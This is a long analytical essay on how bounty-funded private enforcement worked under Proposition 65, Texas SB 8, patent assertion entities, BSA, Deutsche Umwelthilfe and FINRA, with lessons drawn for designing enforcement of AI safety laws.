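California voters passed Proposition 65 after widely reported cases of contaminated drinking water. In it, they declared that state agencies had failed to protect the public. The law requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm.

A business doesn't have to warn people if their exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, the limit is one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020, *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*). The state has converted such limits into specific amounts, called safe harbor levels, for more than 300 chemicals. For other chemicals, the two sides may need expert witnesses to argue over where the limit lies.

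Anyone may enforce the law. A private enforcer first sends a notice to the business, the Attorney General and local prosecutors, then waits 60 days. If a public prosecutor takes up the case in that time, the private enforcer cannot sue. A notice about a missing warning must include a certificate of merit, which states that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the evidence and that the case is reasonable. The enforcer also sends the supporting facts to the Attorney General.

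If the Attorney General thinks the case has no merit, he must tell both sides, but his letter does not stop the suit. If a court later finds that no exposure occurred, it can privately review the evidence behind the certificate and declare the suit frivolous if that evidence was not credible.

A business that loses owes up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The court sets the amount based on factors such as how serious the violation was and whether the business tried to comply. The state keeps 75% of the penalty and whoever brought the case receives 25%, according to the California Department of Finance. A company that sold one product without a warning for 100 days would owe at most $250,000, of which a private enforcer would receive $62,500. The enforcer can also recover attorney's fees.

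### What enforcers choose to pursue

Roybal, McPherson and colleagues, in *Prop 65 Year-End Highlights*, count 5,398 notices sent under California's Proposition 65 in 2024 by about 40 private enforcers, an average of roughly 135 each. The total was up from 4,142 in 2023 and was the highest in any year since the law began. Enforcers sent over 5,000 notices in 2025, according to Wagner, Lizano and Fortelka (2026), in *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends*. Public prosecutors could not easily match this volume. By 2020 they had brought hundreds of suits under the law, while private enforcers had brought thousands.

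Much of this work repeats the same claim. Nearly a fifth of the 2025 notices concerned bisphenol S, a chemical in receipt paper and thermal labels that became subject to penalties only at the end of 2024. Two enforcers have sued hundreds of companies over it. By contrast, Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) notes that no enforcer sent a notice about aflatoxins, toxins that fungi produce in food, until August 2025, although California has listed them as carcinogens since the 1980s. Bounties seem to attract people to claims that are easy to find and copy, which may not be the ones that matter most for health.

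### Why most of the money goes to lawyers

The California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018* lists 829 settlements worth $35.2 million. Its table splits the penalties by the 75–25 rule.

| Where the money went in 2018 | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys' fees and costs | $27.3 million | 77.5% |
| State's share of penalties | About $4.5 million | 12.8% |
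| Enforcers' share of penalties | About $1.5 million | 4.3% |
| Payments in lieu of penalties | $1.9 million | 5.4% |

Payments in lieu of penalties fund related work, such as research or testing, often by the enforcer itself. Their share of the total was larger in 2014, when fees made up 71%, according to the California Attorney General's *Cumulative Proposition 65 Settlement Report 2014*. The Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlements by Year* lists no summary after 2019, so the split may have changed since the number of notices reached its current level.

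Enforcers differ in the size of their settlements and the share that goes to fees. The Center for Environmental Health, a non-profit, reached 56 settlements in 2018 that averaged about $130,000, and 70% of the money went to fees. Ecological Alliance reached 125 that averaged about $13,500, and 93% went to fees. Even small cases need some legal work, which may explain part of the difference in the share going to fees.

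The state's 75% share of penalties probably explains some of it too. Suppose a company is willing to pay $40,000 to end a case. The enforcer and its lawyer receive $10,000 between them if the two sides call the whole sum a penalty, but all $40,000 if they call it fees. The company pays the same either way. The state's share was meant to benefit the public, but it gives enforcers a reason to settle for fees instead of penalties. An AI safety law that capped the enforcer's share of a fine would have the same weakness unless someone also controlled the fees.

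These figures don't include the changes companies promised to make. A company might still have removed lead from a toy under a settlement that paid 93% of its money to lawyers.

### Settlements that leave the danger in place

A court must approve the settlement of any Proposition 65 suit filed by a private enforcer, and the Attorney General may object. The California Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) describes four objections. In one, from a 2024 case against the canned fish company Bumble Bee Foods, the Attorney General argued that the settlement would let consumers' exposure to mercury rise without any warning. In another, from a 2012 case over benzene in propane gas, the Attorney General argued that the agreed warnings would never reach consumers. The courts approved both settlements.

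The other two objections concerned fees. One judge wrote in a tentative ruling that the fees "appear to be excessive" but later approved them. Another judge, in a 2024 case against Amazon, rejected the settlement, and the parties had to renegotiate, which delayed the rest of the agreement. These examples show that a judge may approve a bad settlement even after hearing from an official who has studied it. The Attorney General supplied them to support a reform, so they can't be used to estimate how often courts overrule him.

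A similar case against Walmart shows how repeated claims can pay. Roybal and colleagues report that the enforcer's lawyers asked for $200,000 in fees for a lead case that settled less than four months after the notice. The Attorney General pointed out that the lawyers had sent well over 300 similar notices since 2020 and collected at least $7 million in fees and costs. The court refused to approve the settlement, partly because such experienced lawyers should not have needed so many hours of research.

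The legislature responded with AB 2577, which became law on September 27, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026). A court must now find that a settlement serves the public interest and provides a public benefit. It can presume so if the settlement reduces exposure or adds a missing warning. If only the fees are unreasonable, the court approves everything else at once and decides the fees later, so a dispute over lawyers' fees no longer delays a safety measure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) lists no opposition, and the Assembly had passed its version 77 to 0.

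The new test would make it harder for a court to approve a settlement like Bumble Bee's. An earlier version of the bill would have required every settlement over a missing warning to reduce exposure or add the warning, but the final law only presumes a benefit when a settlement does either. Settlements also still need court approval only if the enforcer has filed suit. If the enforcer and the company settle after the notice but before a suit, they must report the settlement to the Attorney General, but no judge has to review it.

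### Whether products became safer

The Attorney General is critical of some settlements but credits enforcement of Proposition 65 with reducing lead and other toxic chemicals in infant formula, children's jewellery, ceramic tableware and many other products. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) describes 32 interviews with business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. Of those interviewed, 78% said the law had led businesses to reformulate products, and 63% of the manufacturers said it also affected products they sold outside California.

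The companies removed chemicals mainly to avoid putting a cancer warning on a product. Avoiding lawsuits was a further benefit. This suggests that a fairly small penalty can have a large effect if the rule requires the violator to publish something embarrassing. The interviews are weaker evidence of how much the bounties contributed, because a company that removes a chemical to avoid a warning might have done so under public enforcement too.

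Measurements of people's blood and urine are harder to interpret. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, studied 37 chemicals in national health surveys from 1999 to 2016. Levels generally fell across the country whether or not California had listed the chemical under Proposition 65. That could mean the law made little difference, or that companies changed their products nationwide and reduced related chemicals at the same time. Knox and colleagues think scientific attention, regulation and public awareness all contributed. In Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S*, Knox credits Proposition 65 with part of the nationwide decline.

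The study also found that companies avoided the rule by switching to a chemical it did not yet cover. After California listed bisphenol A, used in plastics and can linings, the typical level in people's bodies fell by 15%, while the level of bisphenol S, a close relative not yet on the list, rose by 20%. Private enforcers could do nothing about the substitute until the state listed it, and then they sent hundreds of notices. Private enforcement can be vigorous, but it depends on a public body to keep the rule up to date. An AI developer could likewise replace a prohibited practice with a slightly different one that is just as dangerous.

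### Idling trucks, repair shops and abortion clinics

New York City pays residents to report trucks and buses that idle for more than three minutes, or more than one minute beside a school. The resident films the vehicle and sends the video to the city's environmental agency, which decides whether to bring a case. If the owner has to pay, the resident receives a quarter of the fine, which is $87.50 on a $350 fine. People submit tens of thousands of complaints a year, and some make a living from the rewards.

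The limit is a set number of minutes, so the video can prove most of the case. Owners can still dispute exceptions, for example when a truck needs its engine to run equipment. The city brings the case and collects the fine, so the resident cannot demand money directly from the owner. This prevents residents from taking money to keep quiet, as common informers did, at least once they have sent in the video.

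The Trevor Law Group, a small firm in Beverly Hills, used a much vaguer rule. California's unfair competition law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and until 2004 anyone could sue under it, even if they had lost nothing. In 2002 and 2003 the firm sued thousands of repair shops, restaurants and other small businesses in the name of a consumer group it had set up. It found many of its targets in official online records of minor violations, then offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each.

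The law gave private plaintiffs no share of any penalty. The firm made its money from settlements, because many owners found it cheaper to settle than to hire a lawyer, whether or not they had done anything wrong. The Attorney General sued the firm, and its lawyers gave up their licences in 2003. In November 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which lets only people who have lost money or property bring private suits under the unfair competition law. Non-profits sued several AI developers under that law in 2026.

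Texas created a bounty in 2021 with Senate Bill 8 (SB 8). The act banned abortion once a doctor could detect cardiac activity in the embryo, usually at about six weeks, and left enforcement entirely to private suits. According to Beck's *Popular Enforcement of Controversial Legislation* (2022), anyone could sue a person who performed a prohibited abortion, knowingly helped with one, or intended to do either. A successful plaintiff would receive at least $10,000 for each abortion, plus legal costs. A defendant who won could not recover legal costs under the act.

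A clinic that performed 500 prohibited abortions would have risked at least $5 million. It could not block enforcement in advance by suing state officials, because they did not enforce the law. Clinics therefore stopped most prohibited abortions without waiting for anyone to sue. The number of abortions in Texas fell by about half in the law's first month, although very few people sued.

SB 8 shows that a bounty can deter almost everyone even if almost nobody collects it. Polinsky identified the problem this creates for an enforcer funded by fines, which loses its income when deterrence works. The Texas law did not depend on a permanent enforcer, because any opponent of abortion could sue. But detecting a skipped AI safety test would require continuing work by experts, who would have to be paid even in years without violations. Beck compares SB 8 with the old English informer suits and argues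 against reviving such enforcement widely.

### Rules that suit a bounty

| Law | How an outsider can prove a violation | The limit | What an innocent defendant faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's idling rule | A timed video | Three minutes, or one beside a school | A hearing before a city tribunal |
| Proposition 65 | A laboratory test | Set amounts for some chemicals, disputed amounts for others | Possibly a long trial with experts |
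| Unfair competition law before 2004 | Often public records of minor violations | No general limit | Legal costs that may exceed the settlement demand |
| SB 8 | Testimony or medical records | Detectable cardiac activity | Legal costs it cannot recover under the act, even if it wins |

When a violation is visible, enforcers can work without inside information and officials can check their claims quickly. When the limit is clear, companies know how to comply and enforcers have less room for doubtful interpretations. But even a numerical limit can be unclear. In Proposition 65 cases over cadmium in food, the two sides disagree about whether a company may average a person's exposure over several days, and the answer could determine whether a food is legal.

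The cost of defence matters most when the accused is innocent. In 2014 an enforcer sued Gulf Pacific Rice over lead in its rice. The company won in 2024, after a trial that depended on national survey data about how much rice people eat, and the enforcer appealed. Few companies would spend ten years in court to avoid a $40,000 settlement. Enforcers also filed more than 100 suits over diethanolamine, a chemical in some cosmetics. In June 2026 the Attorney General conceded that requiring a cancer warning for the chemical violated the constitutional right to free speech, so any company that had already settled had paid for omitting a warning the state could not lawfully require.

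Giving businesses a chance to correct a violation can keep their costs down. Since 2013 a bar or restaurant that receives a Proposition 65 notice about alcohol has been able to avoid a suit by promptly posting the warning and paying a small fixed penalty. In 2024 one enforcer sent 143 notices to restaurants in Santa Monica, and Roybal and colleagues report that five had ended in payments of $500. A mass campaign is less frightening when an owner can settle for $500, although some owners may pay without having broken the law.

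Some duties in California's AI safety law, SB 53, would suit a bounty well. Anyone can check whether a large developer has published a safety framework, and a developer that has done so can disprove a false claim by showing a link and the publication date. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex was less suitable because it depended on a disputed passage in OpenAI's framework. Outsiders can't see when a developer secretly skips a safety test, so a bounty for that violation would have to persuade an employee to come forward.

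Legislators could make some hidden violations easier to prove by requiring developers to keep a dated, signed record of each required test. If an enforcer presented reasonable grounds for suspicion, the developer would have to show the record to a judge, in private if it contained dangerous technical details. An innocent developer could then end most cases quickly. Developers could forge the record, but that would involve more employees in the deception, any of whom could report it.

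## Patent assertion entities and associations that live on settlements

A patent assertion entity buys its right to demand money, whereas common informers and Proposition 65 enforcers got theirs from statutes that anyone could enforce. It acquires patents from inventors or other companies, looks for businesses that already seem to use the inventions, and asks them to pay for a licence. If a business refuses, the entity can sue, usually in the hope of a settlement. Like an enforcer financed by fines, it gets its income from the businesses it accuses, but the payments are meant to compensate a patent's owner rather than punish an offence.

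A patent assertion entity makes no products, so a defendant cannot countersue it for infringing the defendant's own patents. It also has few employees and documents, so it can answer the defendant's requests for evidence cheaply, while the defendant may have to search years of engineering and financial records.

### The settlement arithmetic

A defendant compares the demand with the cost of fighting. Let *d* be the cost of its defence, *w* the chance that the claim succeeds, and *A* the amount a court would then award. A defendant that cares only about money will accept any demand *S* for which

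*S* < *d* + *w* × *A*

The first term does not depend on whether the claim has merit. In an invented example, two companies each face a $2 million claim and would each spend $1 million on defence. The plaintiff would spend $300,000 on a trial.

| | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 5% |
| Defendant's expected loss in court | $1.2 million | $100,000 |
| Most the defendant would pay to settle | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |
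| Most it would pay if the loser had to cover the winner's costs | $1.98 million | $165,000 |

The strong claim is twelve times as likely to succeed as the weak one, but its maximum settlement is only twice as large. A plaintiff with the weak claim could ask for $250,000, and the defendant would save money by paying.

The defendant might suspect a bluff, since the plaintiff would spend $300,000 at trial to win an average of $100,000. But a plaintiff can reuse the patent, and much of the preparation, against many companies. If the $300,000 covers twenty suits, each costs $15,000, and even the weak claim is worth taking to court. Twenty settlements of $250,000 would bring in $5 million.

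Making the loser pay, as Becker and Stigler proposed, would largely solve the problem in this example. A defendant facing the weak claim would refuse to pay $250,000, while the strong claim would keep most of its value. However, the rule works only if a losing plaintiff has money. A plaintiff that puts each set of patents into a separate company with no other assets is judgment-proof, just as a violator can be. To make private enforcers bear the cost of bad cases, a legislature would have to require them to post a bond or carry insurance.

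### The Federal Trade Commission's study

Most patent licences are confidential, so researchers had relied mainly on court records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, used its legal power to demand private business data from 22 patent assertion entities. The resulting report, *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016), covers these firms and 327 affiliates that made demands, sued or sold licences between January 2009 and September 2014. It found two very different types of business.

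| | Portfolio firms | Litigation firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the study | 4 | 18 |
| Share of all licences | 9% | 91% |
| Licence revenue | About $3.2 billion | About $800 million |
| Licences that followed a lawsuit against the buyer | 29% | 93% |
| Size of licences | 65% above $1 million | 77% below $300,000 |

Portfolio firms raised money from investors and negotiated licences that often covered hundreds or thousands of patents. Litigation firms had little or no capital, promised the patents' sellers a share of future income, and usually set up a new affiliate for each group of patents they acquired. They filed 96% of the lawsuits in the study and settled two thirds of their cases within a year. The average portfolio licence brought in about 40 times as much as the average litigation licence.

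The FTC compared the $300,000 figure with a survey of patent lawyers, which put the cost of defending such a suit through the exchange of evidence at between $300,000 and $2.5 million. Most litigation licences therefore cost less than the survey's lowest estimate for a defence. The FTC called this "consistent with nuisance litigation", but the figures do not prove that the suits were a nuisance. The FTC did not examine whether the claims were valid, and a valid patent on a minor feature might also be worth only $200,000.

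The firms in the study had to sue, not just send demand letters, to earn small licence fees. This suggests that a private enforcer's letters have little effect unless the recipient expects a lawsuit, and that controlling access to the courts would do more to stop weak claims than regulating letters.

The FTC also compared companies that held wireless chip patents, and found that litigation led to only 1% of the manufacturers' licences but nearly 90% of the litigation firms'. Manufacturers have reason to negotiate because they risk countersuits and damage to their reputations, and also because they trade patent rights with each other. An AI watchdog would resemble the litigation firms in having no models of its own, so a developer could not countersue it for skipping safety tests.

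The litigation firms also sued companies that don't make technology. Over three quarters of the patents in the study involved software, yet retailers made up 10% of defendants and 13% of those who bought licences. Many of these retailers were probably only using products made by others. If an AI safety law also imposed duties on businesses that use AI models, an enforcer funded by settlements might prefer to sue those businesses rather than the developers, who can better afford a long case.

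The FTC recommended reducing the imbalance between the parties in the cost of producing evidence, requiring plaintiffs to disclose more about who is behind them and to explain their claims earlier, and streamlining cases in which one plaintiff sues many defendants on the same theory. These changes would lower *d* without weakening good claims.

### Whether they follow the money

Any enforcer has a reason to prefer defendants that can pay. In *Patent Trolls*, Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019) tested whether much besides ability to pay explains whom non-practising entities sue. These entities are patent owners that make no products, and they include patent assertion entities.

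Patent assertion entities tended to sue companies with a lot of cash. They were about as likely to sue when the cash was in a part of the business unrelated to the alleged infringement as when it was in the related part. A company that made its money from clothing might be sued over its website much as a software company would be. Courts base damages on the use of the invention, so a plaintiff interested only in the merits should care mainly about the related business. Cash did not drive patent suits by companies that make products, such as IBM and Intel, or other types of lawsuit.

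Targeted companies also cut back substantially on innovation after they settled or lost. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that much of the money reached the original inventors.

A post on a University of Akron blog called an early draft of *Patent Trolls* "deeply flawed" and predicted that its most notable results would probably change or disappear before any peer-reviewed journal published it. *Management Science* later published the paper with the finding about unrelated cash still in it, though this does not show that every suit against a rich company was opportunistic.

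The theoretical model in Cohen, Gurun and Kominers's working paper (2014) is more favourable to non-practising entities than the paper's data. In the model, their patent suits can reduce infringement and support small inventors. The suits do harm when the entities become good at bringing frivolous ones, because the cost of defence then drives out companies that would have innovated without infringing any patents.

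### The small inventor's problem

The cost of litigation can also defeat a valid claim. An inventor whose patent is worth $500,000 in damages will not spend $1 million to enforce it, and a large company that knows this can use the invention without paying. A firm that owns many patents can employ specialists and spread its costs, so it might buy this one for $100,000. The inventor then gets some money, and the large company faces a credible threat of a lawsuit.

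In *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), C4IP, an advocacy group for patent holders, argues that investors are more willing to fund a risky start-up if they can sell its patents when it fails. It therefore calls a patent's resale to an enforcement firm "the market working".

The FTC asked the firms how much of the money inventors receive, but it could not give a figure because the firms' accounting methods differed too much. Some recorded payments to lawyers as a cost and others as shared revenue. The negative finding by Cohen and colleagues is better evidence of how much inventors gain, but it is indirect.

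Portfolio firms have a stronger defence than litigation firms. Intellectual Ventures, one of the largest portfolio firms, welcomed the FTC's distinction between the two in *The FTC PAE Report* (2016) and stressed its focus on licensing valuable patents. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the FTC's figures support the distinction. An enforcer with enough capital to wait can ignore small, doubtful claims, but one that starts with no money needs quick settlements to pay its bills. This would be a danger for a new AI safety body with no other funding.

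### Lawsuits and Patent Office rules up to 2026

Patent assertion remains a large business. Non-practising entities filed 650 of the 1,166 patent cases in US district courts in the third quarter of 2026, according to the *Patent Dispute Report* (2026) by Unified Patents, a membership organization that fights such suits. Unified Patents counted 4,531 patent cases by all plaintiffs in 2025, up 12% from 2024. A separate count by LexisNexis, reported in ip fray's *U.S. district court patent infringement cases peaked in 2025*, reached a ten-year high in 2025 and then declined in 2026.

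Defendants can also challenge a patent outside court. In an inter partes review, they ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel a patent that it should not have granted. An early ruling against the patent can end a weak claim before the defendant has paid for a full trial, and that possibility lowers the amount the defendant would pay to settle.

Since 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office has made these reviews harder to obtain. It agreed to hear 68% of requests in fiscal 2024 but only 42% in fiscal 2026 so far, according to the *Post-Grant Report* by the law firm Fish & Richardson. In October 2025 the office proposed a stricter rule (US Patent and Trademark Office, 2025). According to Fish & Richardson, the office would refuse a review if another tribunal had already upheld the same patent claims, or if a court would probably rule on them first. The rule was still not final in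 mid-October 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*).

Many defendants have stopped asking the patent office's appeal board to review patents. They filed 106 petitions in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 354 a year earlier, although more of them now use another procedure, reexamination. The office has recently eased its approach a little. Squires and Duffy (2026), in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, told the board's judges that from November 16 they would again decide whether a challenge was strong enough to hear. The office's director can still reject a petition first on other grounds.

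Lawsuits rose in the year the restrictions began, as expected from the settlement arithmetic, but the annual totals are not enough to establish that the restrictions caused the rise. C4IP defends the restrictions by pointing out that 54% of petitions challenge a patent that other petitions also challenge. A large company can file one challenge after another until a small owner runs out of money, even if the patent is valid. A cheap early check on weak claims therefore needs a limit on how often a defendant can use it.

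### The Business Software Alliance

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), the trade association that objected to California's AI auditing bills, also pursues companies that use its members' software without paying for it. Its power comes from its members' copyrights. A lawyer who had defended hundreds of companies described the process in TorrentFreak's *BSA Pays Disgruntled Employees to Rat on ‘Pirating’ Bosses*. A case often begins with a tip from a current or former employee. BSA then asks the company to audit its computers and, if the audit finds unlicensed software, demands damages.

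BSA began paying informants in 2005. In 2007, after collecting $22 million in settlements, it raised the maximum reward from $200,000 to $1 million, as Qualters (2007) reported in *Anti-Piracy Program Offers $1M Bounty To Whistleblowers*. But informants in a group of cases that The Register (2009) described received about $3,200 on average, and some refused the money.

BSA's current terms set a maximum reward for each range of settlement amounts, generally 5% of the top of the range. A settlement of $150,000 could earn an informant up to $10,000, and only one above $15 million could earn $1 million. BSA decides whether to pay anything. An employee who installed the software cannot claim a reward unless a supervisor ordered the installation, which guards against the staged offences that occurred under other bounty schemes.

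The informant also receives no reward if the dispute leads to a lawsuit, though BSA may then pay for the person's time and expenses, in an amount that doesn't depend on the outcome or the testimony. This probably protects the witness's credibility, since jurors in eighteenth-century England distrusted witnesses who expected a reward. But because an informant gains only if the company settles, an AI safety bounty on those terms would give an employee little reason to report a violation that the developer was certain to contest.

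BSA does not live mainly on settlements. BSA's *Form 990*, its tax return for the year to September 2024, lists these sources of income:

| Source | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Membership dues | $16.2 million | 55% |
| Settlements | $10.2 million | 35% |
| Other | $2.9 million | 10% |

In that year BSA received about 14,500 leads and directed about 3,200 enforcement actions against businesses. Settlement income averaged only about $3,200 per action, so many actions probably brought in little or nothing. BSA spent almost $1 million more than it earned, though its budget also pays for lobbying and publicity.

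Dues let BSA pursue cases that cost more than they recover, because its members also gain when a company starts buying licences. Dues also make BSA answerable to the software industry, so this funding would not suit a body meant to police its members rather than protect their property.

### Deutsche Umwelthilfe and German warning letters

Germany leaves much of the enforcement of consumer and advertising law to competitors and associations. An association that finds a misleading advertisement can send the company a warning letter and ask it to reimburse the cost of the warning and sign a promise not to repeat the violation. If the company breaks the promise, it owes a penalty, usually to the association. If it refuses to sign, the association can ask a court for an injunction.

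Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, is one of the best-known users of this system. Its *Jahresbericht 2025* (2025) reports that in 2024 it earned €3.9 million from what it calls ecological market surveillance, which includes its warning letters. That was 16% of its €24.4 million income, up from 13% the year before. Most of the rest came from donations, membership fees and grants. It also received €61,210 in payments that German authorities had imposed on offenders and assigned to charity, an arrangement similar to the ASPCA's in 1867.

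Deutsche Umwelthilfe says its consumer protection work cost about €5.9 million that year, well above the €3.9 million it earned from market surveillance. But the €5.9 million includes consumer work in its other departments. Its accounts list only €2.6 million of spending under consumer advice and market surveillance, about €1.3 million less than the surveillance income. Enforcement may therefore bring in a surplus that pays for other work, which would give the group a financial reason to keep sending letters even if it makes no profit overall.

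A car dealer raised this objection in court. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the group was not abusing its right to sue. The court held that an association may earn a surplus from enforcement and spend it on other purposes, as long as protecting consumers is not a pretext for raising money.

The German parliament tightened the rules in 2020, after years of complaints about mass warnings over trivial mistakes on small businesses' websites. Under the Act to Strengthen Fair Competition, competitors can no longer recover the cost of a warning about missing information on a website, although associations still can. For a minor violation by a business with fewer than 100 employees, the promised penalty cannot exceed €1,000. Under a limited loser-pays rule that applies before anyone goes to court, a sender whose warning is unjustified owes the recipient's legal costs,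 up to the amount the sender had demanded for its own.

The act also requires business associations to join an official list, as consumer associations already had to. To qualify, an association must not bring claims mainly to earn income from warnings or penalties. Deutsche Umwelthilfe can point to its other income and work. A body funded entirely by penalties would find this condition much harder to meet.

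### What a public mission changes

A patent assertion entity has no reason to stop the conduct it complains about. It sells permission to continue, much as the last common informers sold permission to open on Sundays. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, by contrast, asks companies to change what they do, and its members and donors would object if it sold exemptions. This is the most important difference for a safety rule, because payment alone doesn't remove the danger.

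An enforcer with a mission may also bring cases that earn it nothing. Deutsche Umwelthilfe has brought some cases to change public policy rather than to obtain settlements. It has sued the German government over its climate policy, and in 2025 it won two judgments in the Federal Administrative Court on nitrate pollution.

An association's mission has less effect on which company violations are cheapest to pursue, because a missing label takes minutes to prove, while a hidden defect may take years.

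The effect of Deutsche Umwelthilfe's mission is hard to separate from the effect of its other funding. If its surveillance income fell by half, it would lose about 8% of its budget and could wait for better cases. A body that lived entirely on settlements would lose half its budget, and its staff would be under pressure to send more letters whatever their motives. Neither Deutsche Umwelthilfe nor BSA shows how a public-spirited enforcer would behave if settlements were its only income.

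An AI safety body could reduce the pressure by relying on settlements for only a small part of its income and putting any surplus into a reserve for lean years. A legislature could also require every settlement to be public and to correct the violation. Otherwise a developer might pay $250,000 to settle a claim, and outsiders could not tell whether the claim was weak or the developer had paid to hide a strong one.

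## Self-regulatory organizations and the effect of who pays

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that enforces rules on its own industry under a government agency's oversight. It fines US securities brokers tens of millions of dollars a year, but it budgets as if it will collect no fines. Fees pay for nearly all its work, and most of them come from the firms it polices. A body funded this way has little reason to fine too eagerly, but it may be reluctant to scrutinize the firms that fund it.

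### How FINRA gets its power

In 1938 Congress allowed securities dealers to police themselves through associations overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the next year. It became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it.

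FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Its board includes representatives of the firms and of the public. The SEC inspects its work, and FINRA must file any new fee with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

A case may begin with a routine examination, an investor's complaint or a suspicious pattern in trading data. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. Most cases end in a settlement. If the accused contests the charges, a professional hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry decide the case. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, whose members come from inside and outside the industry. A firm or broker that loses there can appeal to the SEC, which may reduce or cancel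 the penalty but not increase it, and then to a federal appeals court.

FINRA can fine members, order them to repay customers, suspend them or expel them. In 2025 it barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. Some members have challenged these powers in court.

Expulsion from FINRA is a strong threat because the law makes membership compulsory. No law requires AI developers to join a comparable body, so an association they formed could expel a member without stopping it from training models. FINRA also loses little in fees when it expels one of its 3,200 firms, while an association of five equal-sized developers would lose a fifth of its dues.

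### What FINRA does with fines

| FINRA's net revenue in 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees from member firms, after rebates | $990.9 million | 57% |
| Fees for particular services, such as registration and exams | $386.5 million | 22% |
| Contract work, mostly for exchanges and other regulators | $285.6 million | 16% |
| Fines | $77.6 million | 4% |
| Total | $1,740.6 million | 100% |

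The fines would have covered just over two weeks of FINRA's spending. Without them, FINRA would still have had an operating surplus of about $30 million after setting aside $150 million for rebates to its members.

FINRA's published policy tries to keep this money from influencing its decisions. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) sets no minimum amount of fines to collect and does not count on any fines to meet the budget. FINRA does not consider fines when it sets staff pay. It accounts for the money separately, and its board or finance committee must approve each use. They may spend it on only four things:

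- one-off projects that improve FINRA's oversight or help firms comply
- education for investors and firms, and training for FINRA's staff
- projects that new legal, regulatory or audit requirements make necessary
- rebuilding FINRA's reserves if they fall too low

FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million in fines, excluding $3.4 million in improper profits that offenders had to give up. FINRA counted $84.9 million of its 2025 spending as eligible for fine money: $27.7 million on tools for examinations, investigations and discipline, $19.3 million on monitoring the markets, $15.3 million on industry systems such as registration, and $22.6 million on education, training and support for firms.

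The separation is incomplete. The fines fell $10.7 million short of the eligible spending, and FINRA paid the difference from its reserves and surplus. Each extra dollar of fines therefore leaves another dollar in the reserves, which FINRA can use to hold down members' fees, so law-abiding firms gain slightly when FINRA fines others. But the sums are small compared with FINRA's budget, and no employee earns more by imposing a larger fine.

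Fines would also be an unreliable source of income. FINRA imposed only $39.5 million in fines in 2019, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra's fine proceeds to upgrade technology, track trading, educate investors* (2020). In 2025, disciplinary actions fell by 22% to 431, but fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, according to a law firm's count cited by ThinkAdvisor (2026). A single $26 million fine accounted for the increase, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Without it, a body that depended on fines would have had to cut its staff.

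InvestmentNews connects the falling number of cases with the Trump administration's retreat from regulation, but adds that the number has fallen steadily for a decade. Brokers may be behaving better, or FINRA may be growing more lenient, and the number of cases alone isn't enough to tell which. FINRA's income is secure, so it could bring fewer cases without losing money.

### The NASD and the Nasdaq market makers

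FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had allowed serious misconduct to continue for years. It owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers called market makers kept Nasdaq running by standing ready to buy and sell shares. Each quoted a higher price for selling than for buying and aimed to profit from the difference, known as the spread.

In a 1996 report, the SEC found that dealers quoted many stocks only in even eighths of a dollar, such as $20¼ and $20½, although they could have used odd eighths too. The smallest possible spread on those stocks was 25 cents instead of 12.5 cents, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them could lose $250 instead of $125. Some dealers harassed others who offered better prices, or refused to trade with them.

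The NASD knew about this by 1990. One member of its Trading Committee described the practice as an "ethic", and the committee decided to leave it to a trade association. In 1992 a senior executive warned the NASD's management that other dealers were pressuring those who narrowed their spreads, and recommended protecting the dealers under pressure, but the NASD still did not investigate. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz suggested that market makers were tacitly colluding, and the NASD responded with public denials and research intended to discredit them. Its contract with one outside economist let it block publication of the results by paying $1,000.

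Market makers had great influence over discipline. Local committees of industry members decided whether the NASD's staff could bring a case, and then judged it. Market makers had to report each trade within 90 seconds, but between February and December 1994 they reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. That year the NASD brought only three formal cases over trade reporting against firms that belonged to both organizations, a group that included the largest firms in the industry. It brought 16 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned.

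The NASD was much stricter with the market makers' opponents. Some smaller firms used an automatic system for small orders that forced market makers to trade at the prices they had quoted. The NASD listed a telephone number for reporting violations by these firms, carried out special inspections of them and delayed membership applications from similar firms. When the firms filed several thousand complaints that market makers were refusing to honour their quotes, an NASD committee excluded most of the complaints on grounds that contradicted the NASD's own rules.

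Capture can therefore produce harsh enforcement as well as weak enforcement. If the largest AI developers controlled a safety body, they could overlook one another's violations while using strict entry conditions to keep out new competitors.

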